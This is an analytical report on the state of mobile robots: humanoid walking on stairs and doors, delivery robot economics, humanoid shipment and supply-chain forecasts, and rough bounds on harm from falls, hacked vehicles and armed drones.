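A humanoid that puts its foot down on the edge of a stair can slip and fall. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SSR*, trained one to avoid this in simulation, where the software knows the exact height of the ground. It checks about 50 points under the sole and calculates

ρ = 1 − (supported points ÷ all points)

where a supported point is one with ground close beneath it. If 15 of the 50 points hang over the edge, ρ is 0.3. The higher ρ is, the less reward the robot gets. The software also predicts where a moving foot will land, so a bad step costs the robot reward while it can still correct it.

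The researchers trained 4,096 simulated robots at once on a single graphics card, with stairs and gaps that became harder as the robots improved. The real robot uses a depth camera, which measures distances, and a network that learned in simulation which movements lead to good footing. It doesn't calculate ρ. The network works even though the software shrinks each depth image to 36 by 36 pixels.

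*Hiking in the Wild* (2026) gives some evidence that accounting for edges in training helps. Its humanoid walked down stairs successfully in all ten trials, but a version trained without accounting for edges succeeded in only six. The robot had to stand still before switching from its general walking program to the one for stairs.

A depth camera measures the shape of the ground but not its strength, so it can't distinguish firm turf from a bog. The robot has to detect the difference by contact, using its joint and motion sensors. These register when a leg stops early because a step is higher than expected, or when the body tilts because the ground gives way.

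Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, trained a humanoid to combine its camera with its body sensors. Its network receives the last five sets of body readings, covering 0.08 seconds. During training, it learned to predict features of the camera's view from these readings, and vice versa. The robot then went backwards over stairs that its forward-facing camera couldn't see, succeeding in all 20 trials.

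### Forests, tunnels and rough yards

Yu and colleagues' robot walked 1.3 km through an industrial heritage park in 40 minutes, over stairs, rough ground and grassy slopes, without a misstep or a reset. That is about 2 km/h, less than half a normal human walking pace. The walking program follows commands for speed and direction, so the test does not show that the robot could choose its own route.

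Other humanoids have done worse. In *RPL* (2026), a smaller humanoid completed a 50-metre course of slopes, stairs and stepping stones in six runs out of ten, and a single misstep ended a run. Stepping stones are particularly hard because they offer only a few separate places to put a foot. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their way of predicting footholds may not suit stepping stones.

Four-legged robots are steadier, and one of them, ANYmal, has surveyed forests. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) reports five campaigns in Finland, the UK and Switzerland, in which ANYmal surveyed up to a hectare in under 30 minutes. Dense undergrowth was the main obstacle. In a laser scan, bracken looks much like a solid wall, even where the robot could push through it.

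The best-known underground test is the final of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, held in September 2021. Each team had an hour to find 40 objects in a course of tunnels and caves, with one person supervising all its robots. The two best teams found 23 each. Rock blocks radio, so several teams' robots dropped relays behind them to keep a connection to the supervisor.

Wheeled vehicles can go faster. According to DARPA, unoccupied off-road vehicles in its RACER programme covered more than 150 miles of rough terrain in Texas in late 2023, in runs of 3 to 10 miles at up to 30 mph.

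Commercial uses are more modest. IFR's *Autonomous mobile robots and their off-road and outdoor capabilities* (2026) describes a robot that pulls trolleys of tyres between an outdoor store and the workshops of a German tyre company. It crosses gravel and floors too rough for ordinary warehouse robots, couples and uncouples the trolleys itself, and charges without a plug. The company didn't have to alter its buildings or grounds. IFR presents this as a success story and doesn't give a failure rate. The robot covers the same site every day, which is much easier than crossing open country.

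### Mars and the air

In its first Martian year, NASA's newest Mars rover, Perseverance, drove 17.7 km and used its own navigation software to check the ground along 88% of that distance, as Verma and colleagues reported in Science Robotics in 2023. The rover once drove 700 metres without a person reviewing the route.

People on Earth can't steer the rover directly, because a radio signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to arrive, but they choose its destination and usually plot points along the way. In December 2025, NASA engineers had the language model Claude plot the points for two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, and checked the commands in simulation before sending them.

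Perseverance makes the task easier by driving slowly, at no more than about 150 metres an hour. But a slow rover can still get stuck in weak ground. An earlier rover, Spirit, broke through a crust into soft sand in 2009 and never got out.

Drones don't touch the ground, but they have less time to react. In January 2025, Ren and colleagues, also in Science Robotics, described a drone that flew at over 20 metres a second through cluttered places it had no map of, using a laser scanner and an onboard computer. In April that year a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a race in Abu Dhabi, reaching almost 96 km/h with a single camera. The race is weaker evidence about unprepared places, because the drone only had to find gates of a known design.

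A drone that navigates by camera needs visible features on the ground to track. NASA's Mars helicopter, Ingenuity, flew 72 times using this method. On its last flight, in January 2024, it crossed smooth ripples of sand with too few features to track. NASA's investigators concluded that errors in its speed estimate probably led to a landing hard enough to break its blades.

### Stairs and doors

In March 2026, roboticists told Quanta Magazine that Digit and Atlas still couldn't reliably handle every staircase and doorway. Other humanoids have since done well on stairs. Yu and colleagues reported that their robot succeeded in all 20 attempts at going up stairs and all 20 at going down. It also managed a spiral staircase and stairs with open backs, without having trained on either. In September, *Generate, Track, Improve* (2026) described a humanoid that went up and down six staircases. Lyu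 and colleagues reported another 20 successes in 20 attempts in November, although some of the team work for the robot's maker.

Slowness is no longer much of an obstacle either. In *FastStair* (2026), a humanoid climbed 33 stairs at the Canton Tower in Guangzhou in 12 seconds, sometimes taking two at a time.

But 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 14%. At that rate, a robot using 20 flights of stairs a day would fail nearly three times a day. The researchers also chose the staircases themselves. The best humanoids can probably now climb most ordinary stairs, but nobody has shown that they can do so every day without falling.

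Doors are harder because the robot has to walk and use its hands at the same time. It must turn the handle, keep clear of the door as it swings, and stay upright if the door's spring pushes back.

*Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid robot trained entirely in simulation, on doors with randomly varied sizes, handles, springs and lighting. It succeeded 83% of the time on real doors it had never seen, compared with 80% for expert remote operators and 60% for beginners. The operators controlled the same robot through a headset and joysticks, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the robot would do against people opening doors by hand. The robot started one metre from the door and roughly facing it, so it didn't have to find the door.

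*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, Penco and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, in which an expert builds the sequence of movements and corrects it while the robot is running. The humanoid approached and opened a door 23 times out of 23. When a person pulled the door out of its hand, it detected this and tried again. All 23 trials used the same laboratory door on one night. Adapting the program to the break room door, which had a stiffer handle, took an expert almost two hours, and the robot kept falling as it went through.

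The researchers didn't repeat the full walk through the laboratory door because the robot walked too unreliably and a fall could have damaged it. In this case walking was weaker than manipulation, which counts against the common view that robot locomotion is more advanced.

Still, the wider evidence supports that view. The best walking programs succeed in nearly every trial on new stairs and slopes, without demonstrations or adjustment. Figure's robot finished only 56% of its chores in new homes, even though it had trained on those chores. The comparison isn't exact, because crossing a staircase takes seconds and making a bed takes minutes. But there is good reason to expect a difference, because a walking robot can use much the same skill on many surfaces, while a towel and a wheel nut have to be handled in different ways.

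### How far can a robot go?

In October 2026 Figure's chief executive announced that a Figure 03 had walked 560 km on a treadmill in nine days, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026). That is an average of 2.6 km/h. The robot was attached to a power cable, so the test measured its wear, not its range.

On its 2,300 watt-hour battery it would stop much sooner. If walking on a treadmill takes about 460 watts, the robot's average in use, the range is

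energy ÷ power × speed = 2,300 Wh ÷ 460 W × 2.6 km/h = 13 km

The robot would therefore have needed 43 full charges to cover its 560 km. If it has to return to its charger and keep a fifth of its energy in reserve, it can go only 5.2 km away. On rough ground at 2 km/h, the limit falls to 4 km if the robot uses the same power. Walking slowly reduces its range because the computers and sensors use power throughout the trip.

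Communication can set a shorter limit on a robot's range. Calvert and colleagues point out that Xue and colleagues' door-opening program ran on a computer separate from the robot. The robot therefore needed a connection to that computer to keep moving. A robot with all its software on board can travel beyond its signal, but then nobody can advise it or find out that it has fallen. For many jobs, a robot's practical range is probably limited to how far someone is willing to go to fetch it.

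### Starship's pavement robots

Starship Technologies, founded in 2014, makes six-wheeled robots that deliver food and groceries along pavements. Each robot weighs 35 kg and travels at up to 6 km/h, so it can stop easily and is unlikely to hurt anyone badly. Timothy B. Lee watched the robots delivering lunch at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later they still weren't everywhere, and he told Ajeya Cotra he couldn't say exactly why (Cotra and Lee).

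Hindustan Times' *Robots could soon be delivering your pizza* reports that the company's fleet grew from 127 robots in 2018 to 2,414 in 2025, and that the distance they drove per year rose from 116,000 km to 5.2 million km. The fleet therefore grew by about 52% a year. But in 2025 each robot averaged only about 6 km a day, or roughly an hour of driving at top speed.

Lee suggests that the robots needed more engineering to be reliable and easy to repair, that they still needed human labour, and that margins were low. The figures fit the low margins. Starship Technologies (2026) claims that a robot saves $3 to $4 per delivery. If a delivery is a 3 km round trip, each robot makes two a day and saves only about $2,200 to $2,900 a year, which the company, the shop and the customer have to share.

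The need for remote helpers seems a less likely explanation for slow growth in recent years. Starship says it has cut interventions per kilometre by seven-eighths. If that covers the period since 2018, total interventions grew five- to sixfold while the fleet grew 19-fold, so each robot needed about 70% fewer interventions. But Starship hasn't said how often a robot needs help now, and its count may leave out help from strangers. In Finland, a director of its supermarket partner had to ask passers-by not to risk hurting themselves by lifting robots out of snowdrifts.

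The effect of repairs is hard to judge without published costs. Starship has redesigned its robots several times, partly to make them easier to repair, and the newest ones charge wirelessly to reduce wear on the charging ports. Its robots now have a simple backup computer just to get them to the other side if they fail in the middle of a street.

Local opposition has closed some places to delivery robots. *שליחות קטלנית 2026* (וולמן, 2026) reports that San Francisco restricts them and Toronto has taken them off its pavements. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that people in Sheffield damaged Starship's robots, though the company says its trial there ended as planned.

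But rules can't explain why Starship is leaving American universities, where it already had permission to operate. *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* (King, 2026) reports that the company served more than 60 campuses and is moving the 1,200 robots it used there to cities. Starship says it wants to concentrate on groceries and hot food, which suggests that it expects to earn more elsewhere. Low margins therefore look like the best single explanation, with repairs and human help as part of the cost.

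Starship plans to have 12,000 robots by 2027, according to wallstreet-online's *Lieferroboter trotzen Schnee, Eis und dem Fachkräftemangel*. The company had just over 3,000 in June 2026 and, at its past rate of growth, would reach 12,000 in late 2029.

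## How fast could the number of useful robots grow?

Starship's planned fleet of 12,000 would be small next to the world's stock of industrial robots. About five million were at work in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. But The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* notes that most of the robots that automated manufacturing stay in one place and repeat one task. Robots that can move between jobs are only starting to leave the factory in large numbers, and few of them do useful work yet.

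### Counting robots

According to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, factories installed about 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, but the number at work rose by only about 420,000, to 5.08 million. The other 180,000 or so replaced robots that went out of service. A robot's lifetime therefore limits how many can be at work. If makers sold 10 million humanoids every year, the total in service would level off at 20 million if each lasted two years, or at 120 million if each lasted 12.

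The industrial robot market is mature and growing steadily. The International Federation of Robotics expects annual installations to grow about 7.5% a year, reaching 806,000 in 2029. About 59% of new robots handle materials or feed machines, and 16% weld or solder, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*.

Humanoid sales are much smaller but growing far faster. Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, estimates that makers shipped 16,500 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, up 347% on a year earlier, and that Chinese companies accounted for about 97% of them (Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026)). Counterpoint estimates that shipments were over 16,000 in the quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year (IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026)).

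Estimates for 2025 vary more. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids, according to *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026). Counterpoint counted 16,000 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), and IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000. The counts may differ partly because some leave out humanoids on wheels. If 2026 ends at 55,000, the number will have grown by about 320% from Omdia's figure or about 205% from IDC's.

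Forecasts for 2026 have been both too low and too high. TrendForce expected China's humanoid robot output to rise 94%, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*. China shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025 (Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026), so a 94% rise would mean about 28,000, and Chinese makers seem to have passed that by September. Таралеж reports that Bank of America forecast 90,000 humanoids worldwide, which would require the fourth-quarter total to be more than three times the third-quarter total.

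### What the humanoids are for

In the first half of 2026, 60% or more of humanoid robots went to entertainment, data collection and research, about 19% to service jobs such as guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Factories and warehouses therefore took about 4,000 of the 22,000 shipped, and probably installed about 80 times as many industrial robots in the same six months.

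Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments in the same period (WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). The firms may categorise uses differently, since a humanoid that a shopping centre rents to dance could count as either entertainment or commercial. But TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports Smart Analytics Global's view that manufacturing and logistics are becoming the main route to large sales, which is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's 18%.

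Other evidence favours Counterpoint. IDC found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85% of humanoids in 2025. Carmakers testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten each, according to Таралеж. Even in the third quarter of 2026, most of the growth came from robots that deal with the public in parks and shops, while factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept (IT之家). AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in one company's theme parks by the end of the year.

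### A cheap robot and a cheap hour of work

In 2023 Unitree, one of the largest Chinese makers, charged an average of 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) for a humanoid. By 2025 its average price had fallen to 166,400 yuan, or 72% less, according to the Economist article in Hindustan Times.

Part of this fall came from selling smaller robots. In 2023 Unitree sold five humanoids, all full-size H1s, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. The next year it introduced the medium-sized G1, which now starts at 85,000 yuan (Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*, 2026). Full-size robots have also become much cheaper. Unitree lists its newer H2 at $29,900, about 64% less than the average price of the H1, although the two models differ and the list price excludes tax and shipping.

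A robot's low purchase price doesn't include maintenance, supervision or the time people spend correcting failures (Market Business News). It may not include good hands either, since a single Sharpa Wave hand costs more than an H2. Digit, the humanoid with the longest record of paid work, costs about $200,000, or 15 times as much as a G1. Its maker, Agility Robotics, says Digit has worked more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, mostly moving plastic boxes (Modern Robotics & A.I.).

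Economists usually judge a robot by how long it takes to pay for itself. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour. It pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

Now suppose the robot works at half a person's speed and spends 19% of its time charging, like Figure 03, and that one helper on the same wage looks after eight robots. Each hour then saves

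0.5 × 0.81 × $30 − $30 ÷ 8 = $8.40

so the robot pays for itself in about 3,600 hours, or five months. That would still be an excellent investment, provided the robot can do the job and lasts well beyond five months without expensive repairs. For many jobs, price is therefore a smaller obstacle than ability and durability.

### Gears, magnets and mechanics

Elon Musk has said that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, will be among the company's hardest products to mass-produce, because almost all its parts are new and nobody has built a supply chain for them (Таралеж). Binder is more optimistic, because a humanoid uses broadly the same kinds of parts as a car. Car suppliers know how to make motors and batteries, but they don't have production lines for most of the joints a humanoid needs.

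Many robot joints, for example, use a strain wave gear, in which an oval plug turns inside a thin steel cup and pushes the cup's teeth against an outer ring. This gives a high gear ratio in a small space with almost no play. But the cup flexes twice with every turn of the motor, so it needs excellent steel and very accurate teeth. Some leg joints instead use roller screws, whose threads need slow, precise grinding. The joints also need thin bearings that resist tilting as well as carry weight.

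The motors need strong magnets, usually made with the rare-earth metal neodymium. China makes most of the world's supply of these magnets, so a trade dispute can delay robot makers elsewhere. In 2025 Musk said that Chinese export controls on magnets had affected Optimus.

The part in shortest supply sets the limit:

robots per year = the smallest value of (yearly supply of a part ÷ number needed per robot)

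Suppose each robot needs 30 motors and 30 precision gears, and suppliers can make 30 million motors but only 3 million gears a year. The gear supply then limits production to 100,000 robots a year, and making more motors won't help. Ten million robots would need 300 million gears. To make those, gear makers would need many more grinding machines, which other factories would first have to build.

Suppliers also need to expect enough orders to justify the investment. Fortune (2026) reports that weak demand is keeping humanoid makers from true mass production, and that many Chinese orders in 2025 came from state-owned companies. China had more than 140 makers that year, and its government warned of a bubble. Because weak demand discourages suppliers from investing, makers could have too few parts to meet demand if useful robots arrive suddenly.

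More robots also need more mechanics and spare parts. The share of robots available for work is

time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time out for repair)

A robot that works for a week and then spends a week at the factory for repairs is available half the time, so ten million such robots do the work of five million that never need repair. Local repair shops could cut the downtime to a day and raise availability to 88%, but someone has to set up the shops and train the mechanics. AgiBot, which had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, told Global Times that building a prototype, designing it for mass production and setting up suppliers and maintenance are "entirely separate challenges".

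### How long to ten million a year?

At the rate of the third quarter, makers would ship about 66,000 humanoids a year (4 × 16,500). If shipments grow by a factor of G each year, the time to reach 10 million a year is

t = ln(10,000,000 ÷ 66,000) ÷ ln G

If shipments double each year, G is 2 and t is about 7.2 years. At the latest growth rate of 347%, G is 4.47 and t is about 3.4 years.

| Yearly growth | Time to 10 million a year | Basis for the rate |
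|---|---|---|
| 347% | 3.4 years | humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier |
| 100% | 7.2 years | shipments double every year |
| 70% | 9.5 years | Smart Analytics Global's forecasts of 60,000 in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030 |
| 52% | 12 years | growth of Starship's fleet from 2018 to 2025 |

The 347% growth rate is a poor guide to future growth because it starts from fewer than 4,000 robots in the third quarter of 2025, a number so small that one large order could change the rate noticeably. If that rate continued for five years, makers would be shipping more humanoids than the world now makes cars.

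Annual doubling is more believable, but today's sales give little evidence for it either. Laboratories, theme parks and companies collecting data can't buy ten million humanoids a year, so most sales on that scale would have to come from factories, warehouses, building sites and homes, where few humanoids work yet. If only the 18% of humanoids that now go to factories and warehouses count as useful, the starting point is about 12,000 a year, and annual doubling would take 9.7 years to reach ten million.

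Growth could also speed up. A software update that made existing robots reliable at many jobs would let machines bought for research do useful work and bring in customers who are now waiting. Sales trends can't show when that will happen, just as steady progress in driverless software didn't show when the cars would be ready.

### Robots that build robots

People still do most of the work of making robots. If robots did that work, each new robot could help make more, and growth would no longer depend on the number of human workers.

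Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself (Hindustan Times). He argues that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, existing AI will be able to chain them into complex tasks.

Robots could well assemble other robots in a demonstration, but doing it reliably is harder. Xiaomi's humanoid fits nuts with a 98% success rate, so a robot with 300 fastenings would have about six mistakes for someone to find and fix. Assembly is also only the last stage of production. If it made up a tenth of a robot's cost (an illustrative figure), robots that did it for free would cut the cost by a tenth and would not increase the supply of gears and magnets.

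Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, makes a much broader argument. He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, and assumes it could also control machines well enough to replace manual workers. Robots would then do everything from mining to building factories.

To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, he uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list the equipment and buildings each industry uses. He calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if they reinvested everything they made. At that rate, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

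Growth depends heavily on how much output is reinvested. Suppose, for illustration, that machinery worth $100 can make $110 of new machinery in a year, while $10 of the old machinery wears out. If the economy reinvests all its output, it has $200 of machinery after a year. If it reinvests a fifth and people consume the rest, it has $112, and its machinery takes about six years to double. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, partly because extra factories would have nobody to work in them. Binder's own model gives a doubling time of 20 months if the economy reinvests half.

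Robots and chips are a small part of total output in his model, and he finds that making them ten times as expensive hardly changes the growth rate. Robots that wore out ten times as fast would have roughly the same effect, since the economy would have to replace them more often. So poor durability alone wouldn't stop this kind of growth if robots could also do the repairs.

Binder expects growth to be slower at first, with total production taking several years to double after AGI arrives, because there are few autonomous robots and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Robot production would still rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. He adds that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. That works best if the remaining tasks are in places people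 can easily reach and need skills they can quickly learn.

Binder's calculation is useful because it uses data on real industries rather than a trend in robot sales. But it describes what could happen after machines have replaced all the labour in those industries, and gives no evidence that they can.

### Ten to twenty years from a prototype

Timothy B. Lee expects slower growth. He estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the abilities of a person to between 100 million and a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair (Cotra and Lee). He doesn't think anyone has built that prototype yet.

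His estimate is closer to annual doubling than it first appears. Starting at 66,000 a year, annual doubling would take 10.6 years to reach 100 million a year and 13.9 to reach a billion. Cotra asked Lee whether one could extrapolate such a trend once everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough. He replied that manufacturing growth and falling costs are quite predictable once they begin, but that reliability and ease of repair are not. If a motor in the elbow stops working after a week, the robot won't be worth buying, however fast the factory can make it.

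Lee also expects companies to prefer simpler machines for most jobs. A fixed robot may do 90% of a task more cheaply than a humanoid if a person brings it a box of parts. Binder agrees that most robots needn't look like people, and imagines robotic arms in factories and self-driving excavators. The number of humanoids could therefore grow slowly even as machines take over much physical work.

They disagree mainly about whether today's hardware would be good enough if the software were much better. Binder thinks it would, pointing out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and that people have done skilled work through remotely controlled machines since the late 1940s. Cotra also leans towards the view that robots mainly need better software. If they are right, sales of existing designs could rise sharply soon after the software improves.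 If Lee is right, companies would still have to develop durable joints and hands and organise repairs before the 10 to 20 years began.

Teleoperation is a partial test, because it puts a human brain in control of a robot's body. In the shirt-folding and door-opening trials described earlier, expert operators succeeded only about 80% of the time, roughly as often as the robots did alone. That is some evidence against Binder's view, although an AI system might use the same body better than a person working through a headset or a pair of controllers. The trials were also too short to measure wear, which Lee's case mostly depends on.

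Lee told Cotra that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Shipments have since risen rapidly, but mostly to customers who want the robots for performances, research or greeting visitors. Repeat orders from factories that have already worn out their first humanoids would be much stronger evidence against him.

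## How much harm could robots and vehicles do soon?

A robot has to be reliable to earn money in a factory, but it can hurt someone on its first day. Slow growth in useful robots is therefore only partly reassuring about the next few years. A rough limit on the harm comes from multiplying three numbers:

harm ≤ machines within reach × share usable at once × people each machine can hurt before something stops it

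Machines are within reach if a single fault, attacker or AI system could affect all of them. A machine may stop doing harm because its battery runs out, its payload is used up, or a person cuts the power or gets out of the way.

### An upper bound

The table counts people killed or seriously hurt. The shares and the numbers hurt per machine are guesses, and meant to be generous.

| Kind of machine | Within reach | Usable at once | Hurt per machine | Upper bound |
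|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 20,000 (all that AgiBot had built by September 2026) | 20% | 1 | 4,000 |
| Industrial robots | 500,000 (a tenth of the world's stock) | 1% | 1 | 5,000 |
| Driverless cars | 3,600 (Waymo's fleet) | 50% | 5 | 9,000 |
| Connected ordinary cars | 1.4 million (one US recall over a security flaw) | 5% | 1 | 70,000 |
| Armed drones | 25,000 a day (Ukraine's planned supply in 2026) | 100% | 1 | 25,000 a day |

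A humanoid robot could be used to hurt someone only if it is switched on and close to them. Few industrial robots have a person inside their safety fence at any moment. Waymo's cars spend about half the day on the road, while an ordinary car is parked about 95% of the time. When an ordinary car is being driven, its driver can usually still brake.

The bounds are only as reliable as the three guesses behind them, and doubling all three makes a bound eight times as high. One vehicle or warhead could hurt dozens of people in a dense crowd, but most machines in a fleet won't be near a crowd when a fault affects all of them.

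Only the bound for drones can be checked against real events. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says its drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and 27 October 2026 (Kyiv Independent, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). That is about 1,000 a day, or one for every 25 drones in the planned supply. Even at that rate, the total is more than three times the other four bounds added together. Each of those four covers a single disaster, after which people would switch the machines off, whereas armies send out new drones every day.

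### Falls and collisions

If a 70 kg humanoid has its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, toppling over releases

E = mgh = 70 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 620 J

which is about the energy of a 20 kg car wheel dropped from just over three metres. The head lands fastest. If the robot falls like a rigid pole of height L, its head hits the floor at √(3gL), or about 26 km/h for a robot 1.8 metres tall.

A two-tonne car at 50 km/h has about 190 kJ of kinetic energy (½mv²), some 310 times as much as the falling robot. A two-kilogram drone flying at 30 m/s has only 0.9 kJ. But a kilogram of TNT releases about 4,200 kJ, over 20 times the car's energy, so a small, cheap drone carrying a warhead can kill.

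A walking robot that falls can do more damage than a falling pole. Brooks explains that when the robot starts to lose its balance, its motors put a lot of energy into the legs to keep it upright. If it falls anyway, the legs are still moving fast, and cutting the power doesn't stop them, so he advises staying three metres away from a full-size walking robot. He says he was once far too close to a Digit when it fell, and hasn't gone near a walking one since.

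Small humanoids are a poor guide to the danger of large ones. Brooks calculates that a robot twice the size in every dimension needs eight times the energy, because it has eight times the mass. A simple fall releases 16 times the energy, because the robot's centre of mass is also twice as high.

### Safety standards for robots that can fall

The usual way to make a machine safe is to cut its power. This stops a robot arm, but it makes a two-legged robot collapse, and the robot may fall on someone nearby.

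Existing standards mostly don't cover this problem. BSI says that the standard for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving around, and that the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines. The engineering association IEEE (2025) says that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stable by themselves.

ISO is writing a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, which is still a committee draft. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so the standard may not appear before mid-2028. It will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover homes or the parks and shops where many of today's humanoids work. It also won't cover robots whose operator has sole control of their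 speed and direction.

For now, a company can keep a humanoid away from people in a separate work area. In a comment under Brooks's article, someone who seemed to speak for Agility Robotics called 24 months "a conservative timeline" for a robot that could safely leave such an area in a factory or warehouse. Brooks told him not to expect it that soon. A year after the article, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) described an Agility humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling is sensible because the robot then has less far to fall and may stay upright without power, but it works only if the robot detects the person in time.

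Other makers are selling more athletic machines. In October 2026 Unitree launched the H2-X, a humanoid for security patrols and rescue work, with videos of it kicking dents in car doors. The next day it fell while landing a sideways jump at a public show, and its lower right leg came off, according to Lebanon24's *روبوت يستعرض مهاراته القتالية* (2026). One fall is little evidence about the product's reliability, but it is a reason for audiences to stand well back.

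### Accidents at work

The best records of robot injuries cover industrial machines. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years, or between one and two a year. In 2017, more than 5,000 people died at work in the United States from all causes.

Fixed robots accounted for 83% of the 41 deaths, and at least 24 people died while someone was maintaining the robot, often clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor. Kinetic energy is a poor measure of the danger in these accidents, because in 25 cases the machine caught or crushed the person, and a motor that pins someone against a wall can keep pushing. After the first such death in the United States, at a car plant in 1979, the robot kept working for half an hour before anyone found the man.

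Deaths stayed roughly level over the period, while yearly robot installations in factories worldwide rose about eightfold. Injuries seem to have fallen. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims and found that the yearly number fell by 51%. About 85% of the claims involved a week or less off work, and a fifth were for strains and similar injuries, such as a bad back from lifting parts. The researchers searched short accident descriptions for words such as "robot", so they probably missed some cases.

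Severe injuries still happen. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, by Sanders and colleagues, examined reports to the US workplace safety regulator. Suresh and colleagues put the number of those reports at 77, from 2015 to 2022. Sanders and colleagues recommended guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, and better protection against losing fingers.

Robots also take over dangerous jobs. A study of 15 manufacturing industries in 18 European countries found that a 10% rise in robots per worker was associated with about 2% fewer injuries, according to ITIF (2025). Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

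These accidents are weak evidence about humanoids, because almost all of them involved machines that can't fall over or follow a person. Suresh and colleagues also cite international research in which injuries rose in the first years after factories in developing countries adopted robots, then fell as safety rules took effect. Injuries from humanoids could follow the same pattern, and humanoids are arriving before there is a safety standard for them.

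### Taking over robots and cars

A person can misuse their own machine or take over someone else's. Taking over machines is the larger danger for civilian fleets, because thousands of machines run the same software and share its flaws.

Governments and companies already take the risk of hacked vehicles and robots seriously. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States after researchers showed that an outsider could control one remotely. In 2022 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned of flaws in a delivery robot used in hospitals. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to keep certain Chinese and Russian software out of new connected cars, partly because a foreign government might use it to control them. These measures respond to known or feared weaknesses and aren't evidence that anyone has used one to injure people.

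The bound of 70,000 for connected cars is almost certainly much too high. It assumes that an attacker could control every moving car in the recall at once, and that each would seriously hurt someone before its driver could stop it. But a car's internet connection doesn't necessarily give access to its brakes, and models differ in what an outsider could control.

Hacking could become more dangerous because more cars now steer and brake electronically, and a driverless car often has nobody inside who can take over. Anyone who gained control of a carmaker's software update system could also reach all of that carmaker's cars at once. UN rules now require carmakers to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, and the EU has applied them to all new cars since July 2024.

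Humanoid makers have had less time to prepare. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies, most of which focused on physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity. This matters less now, with only tens of thousands of humanoids in the world, than it will if millions work in homes.

### Drones in Ukraine

Armed drones kill and wound far more people than any other kind of robot. Many of those used in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that explode when they hit a target. A pilot steers them by live video, and some have no AI.

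The figure of 302,000 casualties comes from one side in the war. The ministry says it has a video of every hit, but units exchange points earned for hits for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many as possible. According to Ukrainian figures, drones caused about 70% of Russia's losses in September. Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible* cites a Latvian intelligence service that puts the share at 70 to 80% on both sides. This makes the Ukrainian share believable, but not necessarily the total. The ministry's count also leaves out Ukrainian soldiers and all civilians.

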